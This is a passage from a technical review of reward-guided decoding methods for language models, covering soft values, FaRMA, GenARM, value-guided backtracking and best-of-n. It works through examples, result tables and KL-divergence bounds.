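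Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch in exchange for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. They also argue that no prefix length is inherently preferable to another, so none of the tuned distributions is necessarily the best. But users read finished responses, which is a good reason to prefer the distribution for finished responses.

### The score that does reproduce the target

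The proof of Theorem 3 also points to a score that removes the mismatch. The target probability of token v after prefix p depends on the total target probability of all responses that begin with pv, which is

$$\sum_z \pi^*(pvz\mid x) = \frac{\pi(pv\mid x)}{Z(x)} \sum_z \pi(z\mid x,pv)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,pvz)\big)$$

The sum on the right is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's completions of pv. Taking its logarithm and dividing by β gives the soft value:

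$$V_{\text{soft}}(pv) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,pvz)\big)\big]$$

Dividing the total for pv by the total for p then gives the exact next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(v\mid x,p) = \pi(v\mid x,p)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{soft}}(pv)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, V_{\text{soft}}(p)\big)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate next token, so this is the tokenwise rule with the soft value in place of the reward model's prefix score. A decoder that had exact soft values and sampled from the full vocabulary would reproduce the target distribution one token at a time. The distributions for different prefix lengths would also agree, since summing the distribution for i tokens over the last token would give the distribution for i − 1 tokens. Tokenwise guidance is therefore compatible with the RLHF target in principle, but the scores are hard to compute.

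The average has one term for every possible completion, so computing soft values exactly requires the same exponentially long sum as computing the target's next-token probabilities. The average can be estimated from a sample of completions, but the exponential makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose one completion in a thousand has a reward of 10, the rest have 0, and β = 1. The soft value is 3.14, almost all of it due to the rare completion. A sample of 100 completions misses it 90% of the time and gives an estimate of 0. Rashid and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead learned approximate scores for use in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the exponential sums.

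### What happens after the next token

The expected, best-case and soft values are each correct under a different assumption about how the response will continue. Expected reward is correct if guidance stops after the next token and the base model writes the rest. Best-case reward is correct if every later choice is perfect. The soft value is correct if guidance continues at the same strength with correct scores and the goal includes the RLHF penalty for moving away from the base model.

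Controlled decoding uses the expected reward at every step, even though it also guides the next token. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the method is optimal for each token separately, so the decoder chooses early tokens without accounting for how much later guidance will improve the text.

The soft value includes that improvement and subtracts a penalty for it. It is the highest attainable value, from the prefix onwards, of the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence of the continuation from the base model. In the example at β = 0.2, guidance after A produces the good completion 92% of the time, and the average reward is 5.00. The penalty is 2.03, so the soft value of A is 2.97, below the 4 for B. As β increases, the penalty shrinks, and the soft value of A reaches 4 near β = 0.34, above which A is the better choice. The soft value approaches the expected reward as β approaches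 zero and the best-case reward as β becomes very large.

The next table shows what happens when a decoder uses each score to choose between A and B, with β = 1 and equal base probabilities. The last two columns differ only in how the response continues after that choice.

| Score used for the choice | Chance of choosing A | Average reward if guidance continues | Average reward if the base model finishes |
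|---|---|---|---|
| Win frequency | 50.0% | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected reward | 1.8% | 4.04 | 3.93 |
| Soft value | 78.7% | 5.57 | 0.85 |
| Best-case reward | 88.1% | 5.76 | 0.48 |

The best-case score leads to the highest reward when guidance continues and the lowest when it stops. Judged by average reward, A is worth choosing only if 12q − 6 exceeds 4, where q is the probability that the later steps find the good completion. That requires q to be above 5/6, or about 83%. A strongly guided decoder can easily make one later choice between 6 and −6 correctly. If success depended on 20 later choices and the decoder made each correctly 99% of the time, it would succeed 82% of the time, just below the threshold.

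Rashid and colleagues call the preference for B suboptimal because they define the optimal response as the one with the highest reward, however unlikely the base model is to write it. They argue that a prefix's score should not depend on the base model, since the base model is what guidance is meant to improve. That argument makes sense if the only goal is the highest reward. But the RLHF target depends on the base model through its KL penalty, so its exact prefix scores do too, and at β = 0.1 the target favours B.

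The complaint also matters in practice, because a score defined by one base model's completions may not suit another. Mudgal and colleagues tested this by applying a scorer trained with one PaLM 2 model to two others without retraining it. In both cases the method performed on par with best-of-n. This is limited evidence, since models from one family may complete prefixes in similar ways, but the scores remained useful in these tests despite their dependence on the original model.

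### Training a best-case score

Rashid and colleagues published their alternative, FaRMA (faster reward model for alignment), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It learns the best-case reward without searching through all completions. If every prefix scores as much as its best one-token extension, then

$$V(p) = \max_v V(pv)$$

Applying the equation again at each later token gives the reward of the best complete response that begins with p. Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, does the same when it values an action by the best result available afterwards. Here the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the only reward comes at the end of the response.

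Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses, which links the model's scores to what people preferred. The second makes the scores consistent with each other. Rashid and colleagues take prefixes from the preferred responses and penalise the squared difference between each prefix's score, V(p), and the highest score among its one-token extensions. This step uses no preference labels.

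Computing the maximum with an ordinary reward model would take one call for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA's reward model needs only one call because it has a language model's architecture, which produces a number for every possible next token in a single pass.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. By definition, a prefix of the best response gets that response's reward as its score, and no prefix can lead to a higher reward. The guarantee covers only the scores, not the text the decoder generates from them.

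Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), treats text generation as a deterministic control problem, because the new prefix is always the old one plus the chosen token. On this view, it is natural to score an unfinished text by its best possible completion, since a decoder with full control can always choose the tokens that lead there. But FaRMA's decoder does not have full control, because it samples tokens and still gives weight to the base model's probabilities.

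This matters most when the good completion is rare. Suppose the base model follows A with the good completion once in a million times, instead of half the time, and otherwise writes the bad one, which has a reward of −6. The best-case reward of A is still 6, so at β = 1 the decoder chooses A 88% of the time. If one later token decides the outcome, the decoder then produces the good completion only 14% of the time, and responses that begin with A have an average reward of −4.3. The soft value of A falls to −5.85, so the decoder would have favored B if it had used soft values.

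### FaRMA's results

Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the base model, and on HH dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. The main reward models were about the same size as the base models. A held-out reward model scored the finished responses. They compared FaRMA with other methods, including CARDS, the block-by-block method of Li and colleagues, and two ways of fine-tuning the language model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

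To measure diversity, they generated ten responses to each prompt and computed ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, between every pair. Lower overlap means more varied responses. The results for TL;DR, with rewards averaged over 100 samples, were:

| Method | Average reward ± standard error | Total minutes | Model calls per response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | – | 0.20 |
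| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 657 | – |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 663 | 0.24 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 642 | 0.22 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 338 | 0.49 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 107 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | – | 0.21 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | – | 0.20 |

For HH dialogue, the rewards are averages over only 50 samples:

| Method | Average reward ± standard error | Total minutes | Model calls per response | Overlap |
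|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 | – | 0.29 |
| ARGS | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 | 790 | – |
| Controlled decoding | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 | 698 | 0.33 |
| PARGS | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 | 845 | 0.33 |
| CARDS | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 | 438 | 0.86 |
| FaRMA | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 | 180 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 | – | 0.34 |
| PPO | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 | – | 0.42 |

FaRMA is clearly faster than the other tokenwise methods, taking about a sixth of their time on both datasets. Smaller reward models made it even faster on HH. It scored 1.56 in three minutes with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and 1.49 in two minutes with a 400-million-parameter one, which matched the time of the unguided base model.

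The evidence that FaRMA produces better text is weaker. On TL;DR, FaRMA's lead over PARGS is 0.49, about twice the standard error of the difference if the scores are independent. On HH, the lead is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.25. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt could be more precise. On UltraFeedback, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and also 50 samples, PARGS scored −1.01 and FaRMA −1.20, again well within the margin of error.

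Rashid and colleagues describe FaRMA's responses as more diverse than those from the base model, DPO, PPO and CARDS. The HH figures support this, but on TL;DR the base model and PPO had slightly lower overlap, and the differences are too small to matter. FaRMA's lower overlap than the base model on HH is unexpected, since guidance usually concentrates probability on fewer responses. This may be because FaRMA favours tokens that the base model rarely chooses. Varied responses are not necessarily good, though the average reward did rise.

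These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the best-case score, because FaRMA also differs from PARGS and controlled decoding in its architecture and training. The speed does not require a best-case score. Troshin (2025), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, simplified the reward model used in reward-augmented decoding so that it needs only one call per generated token. The simplified model performed on par with the more flexible original on detoxification and sentiment control.

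Neither table includes best-of-n. Rashid and colleagues left it out because CARDS had achieved higher rewards with less computation in earlier work. But the results for CARDS depend on a reward threshold, which they set to the average reward of DPO, and they acknowledge that a higher threshold could increase the reward but make decoding much slower. The CARDS scores here are therefore not an upper limit on what best-of-n would have scored. In their earlier tests on HH, with different models, best-of-n scored higher than PARGS.

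A rough calculation suggests how much the missing row could matter. On TL;DR, FaRMA's 107 model calls use about as much compute as two unguided responses, because the base model and the reward model are the same size. A standard error of 0.18 over 100 samples implies that the base model's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.8. The calculation also assumes that half of that variance lies between responses to the same prompt, that rewards follow a normal distribution, and that the reward model choosing the winner agrees perfectly with the held-out one. Best-of-2 would then gain 0.72 over the base model, best-of-3 would gain 1.08, and best-of-10 would gain 1.96, compared with FaRMA's 1.07. On these assumptions, which favour best-of-n, FaRMA beats best-of-2, which uses about the same compute, but clearly loses to best-of-10. At the base model's speed, best-of-10 would take about 20 minutes,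 less than ARGS, PARGS or controlled decoding took.

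## How small scoring errors add up over many steps

Tokenwise guidance can produce a distribution far from its target even when every prefix score is nearly right. Each guided choice adds a small error that the decoder never goes back to correct, and a long response contains hundreds or thousands of these choices. Some errors only change which of several good answers appears, while others cancel the benefit of guidance.

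Compounding error is a known problem in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the system's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake can lead to situations that the expert never demonstrated.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analysed the equivalent problem for guided text. It uses the soft value in exponential form, so V(p) is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's completions of p. Exact guidance picks each next token v with probability proportional to π(v | x, p) × V(pv). For tasks that a response either passes or fails, exp(β × reward) becomes 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. V(p) is then the base model's chance of passing from p, and the target is the base model's distribution over passing responses.

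A real decoder can only estimate V. If the estimate is 10% too high, the error at β = 1.5 is equivalent to 0.064 reward points, far below the 0.5 points of noise in the earlier example of sibling tokens.

### A 10% error in favour of one token

In the first example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the base model picks each with probability 1/3 at every step. A response passes if it contains no c, so the target makes every string of a's and b's equally likely. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever a prefix ends in a, and exact otherwise. The decoder then weights a, b and c in the ratio 1.1 to 1 to 0, so it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5.

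Over H tokens, the expected number of a's rises by 0.0238 × H, while the standard deviation is √H/2, so the shift measured in standard deviations grows in proportion to √H. The fourth column of the table shows how often someone could tell from a single output whether it came from the target or the guided decoder, if both were equally likely beforehand.

| Tokens | Extra a's | Shift in standard deviations | Correct guesses | KL divergence from target (nats) |
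|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 59% | 0.11 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 68% | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 4.8 | 99% | 11.3 |

At 10,000 tokens, half of the target's outputs contain 5,000 a's or fewer, but the guided decoder produces such an output only about once in a million attempts.

Every guided output still passes, however, because any prefix that contains c has a value of zero, and a 10% error on zero is still zero. The errors therefore don't matter to someone who needs only one passing answer, but they do distort the distribution of outputs. If a and b were two writing styles that earn the same reward, long texts would lean towards one of them because of the scoring errors alone.

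Random errors don't cancel out. Suppose the estimate favours a at odd positions and b at even positions. The a's and b's now appear equally often on average, but the KL divergence and the share of correct guesses are the same as before, because swapping the names of the two tokens at even positions turns this into the original example.

Best-of-n would have almost no chance of producing a passing output here, because an unguided sample of 400 tokens passes with probability (2/3)^400, which is less than one in 10^70. Any passing outputs would have exactly the right distribution, since best-of-n would score them all equally.

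### A score that arrives one token late

The second example is worse for tokenwise guidance, because the output itself fails to improve. The base model chooses between two tokens, 0 and 1, with equal probability. The reward is the share of 1s in the response. Rohatgi and colleagues set the guidance strength equal to the response length, so each additional 1 multiplies a response's weight by e. In the target distribution, each token is then a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, which is also the average reward.

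If the value estimate lags by one token, each prefix gets the true value of the prefix one token shorter, so the candidates 0 and 1 receive the same score after any prefix. Guidance then has no effect, the decoder samples from the base model, and the average reward stays at 0.50. After subtracting the KL penalty, the guided decoder still scores lower than the target, 0.50 against 0.62.

At any length, these estimates are too high by a factor of only 1.86 after a 0 and too low by a factor of 1.46 after a 1. A reward model with this defect would also do very well on the correlation tests described earlier, since a 99-token prefix predicts the reward of the 100-token prefix almost perfectly.

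The same lag barely affects best-of-n. With 100-token responses, the share of 1s has a standard deviation of 0.05 across samples, so best-of-10 would average about 0.58. Ignoring the last token of each finished response would hardly change the ranking of the ten candidates. The lag matters much more when comparing candidate next tokens at a single step, because those candidates differ only in the token the score ignores.

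### When errors do not grow

Both examples have estimates that disagree with each other from one step to the next. Rohatgi and colleagues call an estimate consistent if every prefix has the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$\hat V(p) = \sum_v \pi(v\mid x,p)\,\hat V(pv)$$

A consistent value estimate is the exact value function for some reward, though perhaps the wrong one. The decoder then samples exactly from the target distribution for that reward, so the only remaining error is the difference between that reward and the intended one on complete responses.

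The estimate in the first example is inconsistent because, for a prefix without c, it differs from the average of the estimates for the three extensions. That average is (1.1u + u + 0)/3 = 0.70u, where u is the true value of an extension that also avoids c. The prefix's own estimate is 0.73u if it ends in a and 0.67u if it ends in b.

Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the guided distribution and the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. If a consistent estimate is never off by more than a factor of κ, the distance is at most √(2 log κ) for responses of any length. With κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.44. Without consistency, their bound is H times as large for a response of H tokens, so with the same κ it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, for responses of three or more tokens. Even the 0.44 bound is loose,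 because a direct calculation gives a limit of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, when the estimated value of every complete response is within a factor of 1.1 of the true value.

A consistent scorer can still be inaccurate. Consistent estimates could cause the same drift towards a, but over 400 tokens they would have to give the all-a string a value 1.1^400 times that of the all-b string, a factor of more than 10^16. A decoder with consistent estimates can therefore drift far only if its scores for complete responses are badly wrong, and those are the scores that preference data can test.

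### Whether GenARM has consistent scores

Rohatgi and colleagues mention one way to guarantee consistency, which is to train a language model π̃ to write the desired text and define the value of each extension as the value of the prefix times π̃(v | x, p) / π(v | x, p). They cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which values defined implicitly like this gave better token-by-token guidance than values from a separately trained scorer, and they offer consistency as the explanation.

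Autoregressive reward models look similar. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a second language model, q, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and uses q's summed log-probabilities as the reward. The decoder then picks each next token with probability proportional to π(v | x, p) × q(v | x, p)^β. *UniARM* (2026) uses the same kind of reward to guide generation toward several objectives at once.

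With this design, the scores of all complete responses determine the score of every prefix, because q's probabilities for the next token must sum to one. Rashid and colleagues found that ordinary reward models lack this constraint. Xu and colleagues prove that q can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so GenARM can in principle express any target distribution that an ordinary reward model can.

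But GenARM's decoder does not generally sample from that target. At each step it divides by a constant that makes the next-token probabilities sum to one:

$$c(p) = \sum_v \pi(v\mid x,p)\, q(v\mid x,p)^{\beta}$$

The probability of a whole response is therefore π(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) divided by the product of c over all its prefixes. The target divides by the same Z(x) for every response. The two agree only if the product of the c's is the same for all responses, and training does not enforce this.

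A two-token example at β = 1 shows how large the difference can be. Both models consider A and B equally likely as the first token. After B, both give the same second token a probability of 90%. After A, the base model gives one token 90%, but the reward model gives it 10%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each second token and adding the results gives c = 0.82 after B and c = 0.18 after A. In the target, only 18% of responses begin with A, because every continuation of A is unlikely under one of the models. GenARM begins with A 50% of the time because its score for the first token doesn't account for the later conflict.

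If q fits the reward perfectly, its probability for a next token comes from summing the exponentiated rewards of all possible completions with equal weight, even incoherent ones, whereas the correct value weights each completion by its probability under the base model. One can always construct a consistent value function from the distribution GenARM samples from, but the length-free bound only helps if that function is close to the true one on complete responses, and GenARM's loss doesn't include the constants by which the two differ.

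GenARM's results are nonetheless good. Xu and colleagues repeated the ARGS evaluation on dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter base model and GPT-4 again as the judge. GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. It won 48% and lost 45% against DPO fine-tuning, whereas ARGS won 24% and lost 71%.

GenARM had a higher win rate than best-of-16 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, while writing one response instead of sixteen. This held for base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and all the reward models had 7 billion. ARGS often degenerated into gibberish as its responses grew longer, which is consistent with accumulating errors.

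These comparisons can't show that consistency is the reason for GenARM's lead. GenARM used a different kind of reward model from ARGS and best-of-16, so better token scores could explain the lead whether or not errors accumulate more slowly. Plotting quality against response length for both kinds of scorer, or measuring how much c varies between prefixes, would be a more direct test.

### Beam search with exact values

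Beam search keeps several prefixes as a safeguard against one bad choice. It extends each of W prefixes with every possible next token, keeps the W extensions with the highest scores, and repeats. At W = 1 it is a greedy decoder that follows the scores alone. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search fails even though every value is exact.

Responses are 20-token strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the base model. A response gets a reward of 1 if its first token and last ten tokens are all 0, 1/512 if it starts with 1, and 0 otherwise. The value of a first token is the expected reward when the base model completes the response. If the first token is 0, the last ten tokens are all 0 with probability 1/1,024, so the value is 1/1,024. If the first token is 1, the reward is always 1/512, so the value is twice as high.

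For the first ten tokens, every prefix that starts with 1 outscores every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth token there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, enough to fill a beam of any width up to 512. Beam search discards every prefix that leads to the best response and returns a response with a reward of 1/512, or about 0.002.

Tokenwise sampling with the same values returns a best response a third of the time, for an average reward of just over 1/3. Best-of-512 returns one 22% of the time. Beam search with 512 prefixes does much worse than either because it ranks prefixes by the average reward of the base model's completions, not by the best reward each prefix can reach. Ranking by the best reachable reward would let a beam of any width find a best response.

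Rohatgi and colleagues build a similar example with soft values, in which beam search gets a reward of 0.5 and sampling from the target averages about 0.67. They also point out that beam search gets a higher reward than sampling in other cases. Their examples show that a wider beam can still fail in the ways a greedy decoder does, however good the scorer is, but not that beam search is generally bad.

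### Letting the decoder go back

In the lagged example, the score after the next token reveals whether the previous token was a good choice. A decoder that could delete tokens would be able to use this information. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, value-guided backtracking (VGB), treats generation as a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. From a prefix p, the walk can add a token or delete the last one, with these weights:

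- adding the token v has weight π(v | x, p) × V̂(pv);
- deleting the last token of p has weight V̂(p).

The walk takes each move with probability proportional to its weight. The analysed version also stays where it is half the time so that it settles into a stable distribution.

Excluding idle steps, the walk in the first example deletes the last token 51.2% of the time when it is an a and 48.8% of the time when it is a b. It adds slightly too many a's but also deletes them slightly more often than b's. The correction is stronger in the lagged example, where the walk adds 0s and 1s equally often but deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%. These figures apply away from the first and last tokens of the response.

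The method ends up with the right distribution because forward and backward moves have equal weights once the weights at each prefix are multiplied by the base model's probability of that prefix. The weight of moving from p to pv and the weight of moving back then both equal π(pv | x) × V̂(pv). In a walk with symmetric weights, the long-run share of time at a point is proportional to the total weight of the moves available there. A complete response y has only one available move, deletion, so the walk's time there is proportional to π(y | x) × V̂(y). If V̂(y) is the exact exponentiated reward, this gives the target distribution regardless of errors in the prefix scores.

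Like best-of-n, VGB therefore relies on the reward model's score for the finished text, which is the kind of score the model was trained to give. That score determines how often each response appears, and prefix scores only affect how quickly the walk reaches those frequencies. VGB also inherits the reward model's faults, so a finished text that exploits them keeps its inflated probability.

### How many steps backtracking takes

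Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if no prefix estimate is off by more than a factor κ, the number of steps the walk needs to get close to its long-run distribution grows roughly with H² × κ⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to restart, which can add another factor of H, though a known modification removes it. The random walk comes from Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 work on sampling and counting, which used approximate counts where this method uses approximate values.

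With exact values, the total weight of adding a token equals the weight of deleting one, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. Starting from an empty response, it therefore takes H² moves on average to reach a depth of H tokens. For 128 tokens, that is 16,384 moves, the same as the number of tokens in a best-of-128 run. Caching the scores of prefixes that the walk revisits would reduce the computation.

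The factor κ⁴ may be a bigger obstacle with real reward models. At β = 1.5, an error of half a reward point makes κ about 2.1 and κ⁴ about 20. An error of two points makes κ about 20 and κ⁴ about 160,000. This is an upper bound, and the walk may do better, but the bound guarantees little when the scorer's errors reach several points.

The proof also requires the error limit to hold for every prefix, which ordinary training can't ensure. A second theorem instead limits the average error over prefixes from the target distribution. The step count then grows with about H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. VGB has a reasonable chance of producing typical target responses, but not necessarily with the same probabilities as the target. If the number of VGB outputs drawn is proportional to the response length, the best of them would have an average reward comparable to the target's, at least when the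 reward is pass or fail.

Some weaker conditions on the scores' accuracy are not enough for any method to work efficiently. Suppose exactly one 100-token binary string passes, and the estimated value is 0 for every prefix in the first half. These estimates are off by at most 2^(−50), yet finding the string still takes on the order of 2^50 attempts, because the scores don't distinguish between prefixes until halfway. Rohatgi and colleagues show that scores with a small average error over the base model's own outputs can be equally useless. Training a scorer on base-model completions normally limits these kinds of error, so a low training error doesn't establish that backtracking will work.

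### Experiments with backtracking

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues save time by stopping the walk at the first complete response it reaches, which they acknowledge can bias the output.

They first repeated the a, b, c task with small neural networks that had learned the values from sampled completions. For lengths from 5 to 10 tokens, VGB's outputs had a lower KL divergence from the target than tokenwise sampling's, and the gap widened with length. VGB's step count grew roughly with the square of the length when training data was plentiful, and considerably faster when it was scarce.

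In a second synthetic task, the lag arose during training. Tokens came in groups of four or five, and the last token of each group showed whether the sum of the others was odd or even. A response passed if all the sums were even. The networks learned to read the last token long before they learned to compute the sum, so for much of training they detected a mistake one token too late. With this lag, a tokenwise sampler gets each group right half the time, so it gets eight groups right in one of every 256 attempts on average. During this phase of training, VGB found passing responses in less running time than tokenwise sampling, despite its extra moves.

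Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer language model to write balanced strings of round and square brackets (a Dyck language). Square brackets made up 80% of the training data. They gave the model an opening of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time, and trained a value function on 10,000 of its completions. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method. Every method used learned scores and had no access to the true answer. The "best of" methods sample several short continuations, keep the one with the highest value and repeat.

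| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tokenwise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, every 16 tokens | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB's backtracking raised accuracy from 58% to 93% with the same value function, so the value function contained information that tokenwise sampling had failed to use. Choosing the best of eight tokens at every step was even more accurate and took a third as many steps, but it produced only 18 different correct completions. VGB's advantage is that it combines high accuracy with variety. The momentum version, which makes the walk more likely to keep going in the same direction, cut the number of steps by 80% and reduced variety slightly.

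Counting steps somewhat understates how much computation VGB needs. Each move requires a value for all eight tokens in the vocabulary, which comes to about 3,100 values per completion without caching, compared with 136 for best of 8 at every token.

The table's result for 16-token blocks is nearly a test of ordinary best-of-n, because a full completion is 17 tokens. It scores 58.4%, close to the ceiling of 60%, which is the chance that at least one of 32 samples is correct when the base model succeeds 2.8% of the time. Even with a perfect judge of finished answers, matching VGB's 93% would take 95 samples, or 1,615 tokens. When the base model rarely writes a good answer, step-by-step guidance can use less compute than best-of-n, as long as it can undo its mistakes.

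The case for VGB is weaker in a further comparison. Rohatgi and colleagues took 12 difficult openings, gave the methods the true reward for finished strings, and measured how far the positions of opening brackets departed from the target distribution. VGB had a lower error than tokenwise sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. But resampling from the base model until a correct string appears gives exactly the right distribution and needs no value function. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so at a length of 17 tokens backtracking saved about a third of the steps but was less accurate. Its advantage should grow with length, because the number of steps resampling needs can rise exponentially.

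The Python task used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general-purpose language model with half a billion parameters, to write test cases of up to 32 tokens for a simple list function. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than tokenwise sampling, with an error of 70 against 92, a gap of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the lists and the share of distinct outputs. VGB's accuracy advantage on this task appeared when the value function used the language model's internal states averaged over all generated tokens, but disappeared when it used only the last token's state.

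Rohatgi and colleagues also had the same model write sentences without the letter "e". The standard method rules out any token that contains the letter, and one of its outputs included the word "hamburgars". Each token was allowed, but by then the sentence had no good way to continue. They gave VGB a crude value function, which multiplied the value by a fixed factor for each token still to come. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than the standard method's across a wide range of settings for that factor.

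None of these tests involved a reward model trained on human preferences, a response longer than 50 tokens or a language model of the size people normally use. The follow-up work has mostly extended the theory. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) proves that VGB is a special case of a Markov chain with rewinding. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that fill in the blanks of a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. The walk goes back by blanking out a token again, and it still converges quickly when the value estimates are off by a substantial factor. Adding momentum shortens the time to a first complete text.

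## How far each method moves from the base model

In the bracket task, the base model wrote a correct completion only 2.8% of the time, which left best-of-n with little to choose from. Many tasks are easier than that. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent samples is correct is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 8, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 94%. A selector that always recognised a correct answer would raise accuracy from 30% to 94% without any guidance. With p = 0.01, eight samples contain a correct answer only 8% of the time, and reaching 94% takes about 284 samples.

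Guidance has to be very accurate to match best-of-8 in the easier case. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be right, and the base model is equally reliable at each one. A 30% success rate means it gets 94.2% of tokens right. To match best-of-8's 94% success rate with a single answer, a guided decoder must get 99.7% of tokens right, which means removing about 95% of the base model's errors. The requirement is looser for real answers, but real selectors also make mistakes, which lowers best-of-8's success rate.

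### Coverage of whole responses and of single tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues use coverage to compare the cost of sampling whole responses with the cost of sampling token by token. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

For a pass-or-fail task where the base model passes with probability p, the ratio of target to base probability is 1/p for every passing answer, or about 3.3 when p = 0.3. A decoder that draws complete responses and accepts or rejects each one needs a number of draws roughly proportional to C_seq to sample from the target, so a smaller C_seq is better.

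Token-level coverage is the largest such ratio for a single next token. A decoder with exact values can accept or reject each token as it goes, so the computation it needs grows with the token-level ratio times the length. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the token-level ratio can be as low as 2 while the sequence-level ratio is 2 to the power of the length.

Suppose a task has one correct answer of 20 tokens, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2. A complete sample is correct once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million, so finding the answer this way takes some 21 million tokens on average. Perfect guidance needs about two draws per token, or 40 in total. Each extra token in the answer doubles the number of complete samples needed, but adds only about two draws with perfect guidance.

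The advantage depends on accurate prefix scores. If the scores lead the decoder to the correct token 90% of the time, one guided answer succeeds 12% of the time, which is far better than one in a million but well below the 94% that best-of-8 can reach when the base model succeeds 30% of the time. If the scores carry no information about the latest token, as in the lagged example, the success rate falls back to one in a million. The case for guidance is therefore strongest when the base model rarely succeeds and there is a good way to score unfinished text.

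### The limit on best-of-n

Coverage describes how far a method has to move from the base model. KL divergence measures how far it does move, and for best-of-n there is a simple upper limit:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model comes from ranking the base model's responses by reward. Let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given response. If ties are negligible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample and has density n × u^(n−1) for the best of n samples. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n selects, which is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. For these responses, E[log u] is −1/n, so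 the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though researchers commonly treated it as exact. It is close to exact when the base model has so many possible responses that samples rarely repeat. When there are two equally likely responses and one is better, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already clearly overestimated the divergence at around n = 20. Published plots of reward against divergence that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look, if anything, slightly worse than it is.

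Best-of-n also limits how likely any individual response can become. It can return a response only if that response is among the n samples, so the chance of returning it is at most n times its probability under the base model. If the base model writes something abusive once in a million attempts, best-of-10 returns something abusive at most once in 100,000, even if the reward model gives abusive text the highest scores. Neither limit depends on the length of the response.

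Best-of-n gains a lot of reward for the distance it moves from the base model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a method that moves K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-10 moves 1.40 nats, so its ceiling is 1.67σ. The expected best of ten normal draws is 1.54σ above the mean, or 92% of that ceiling.

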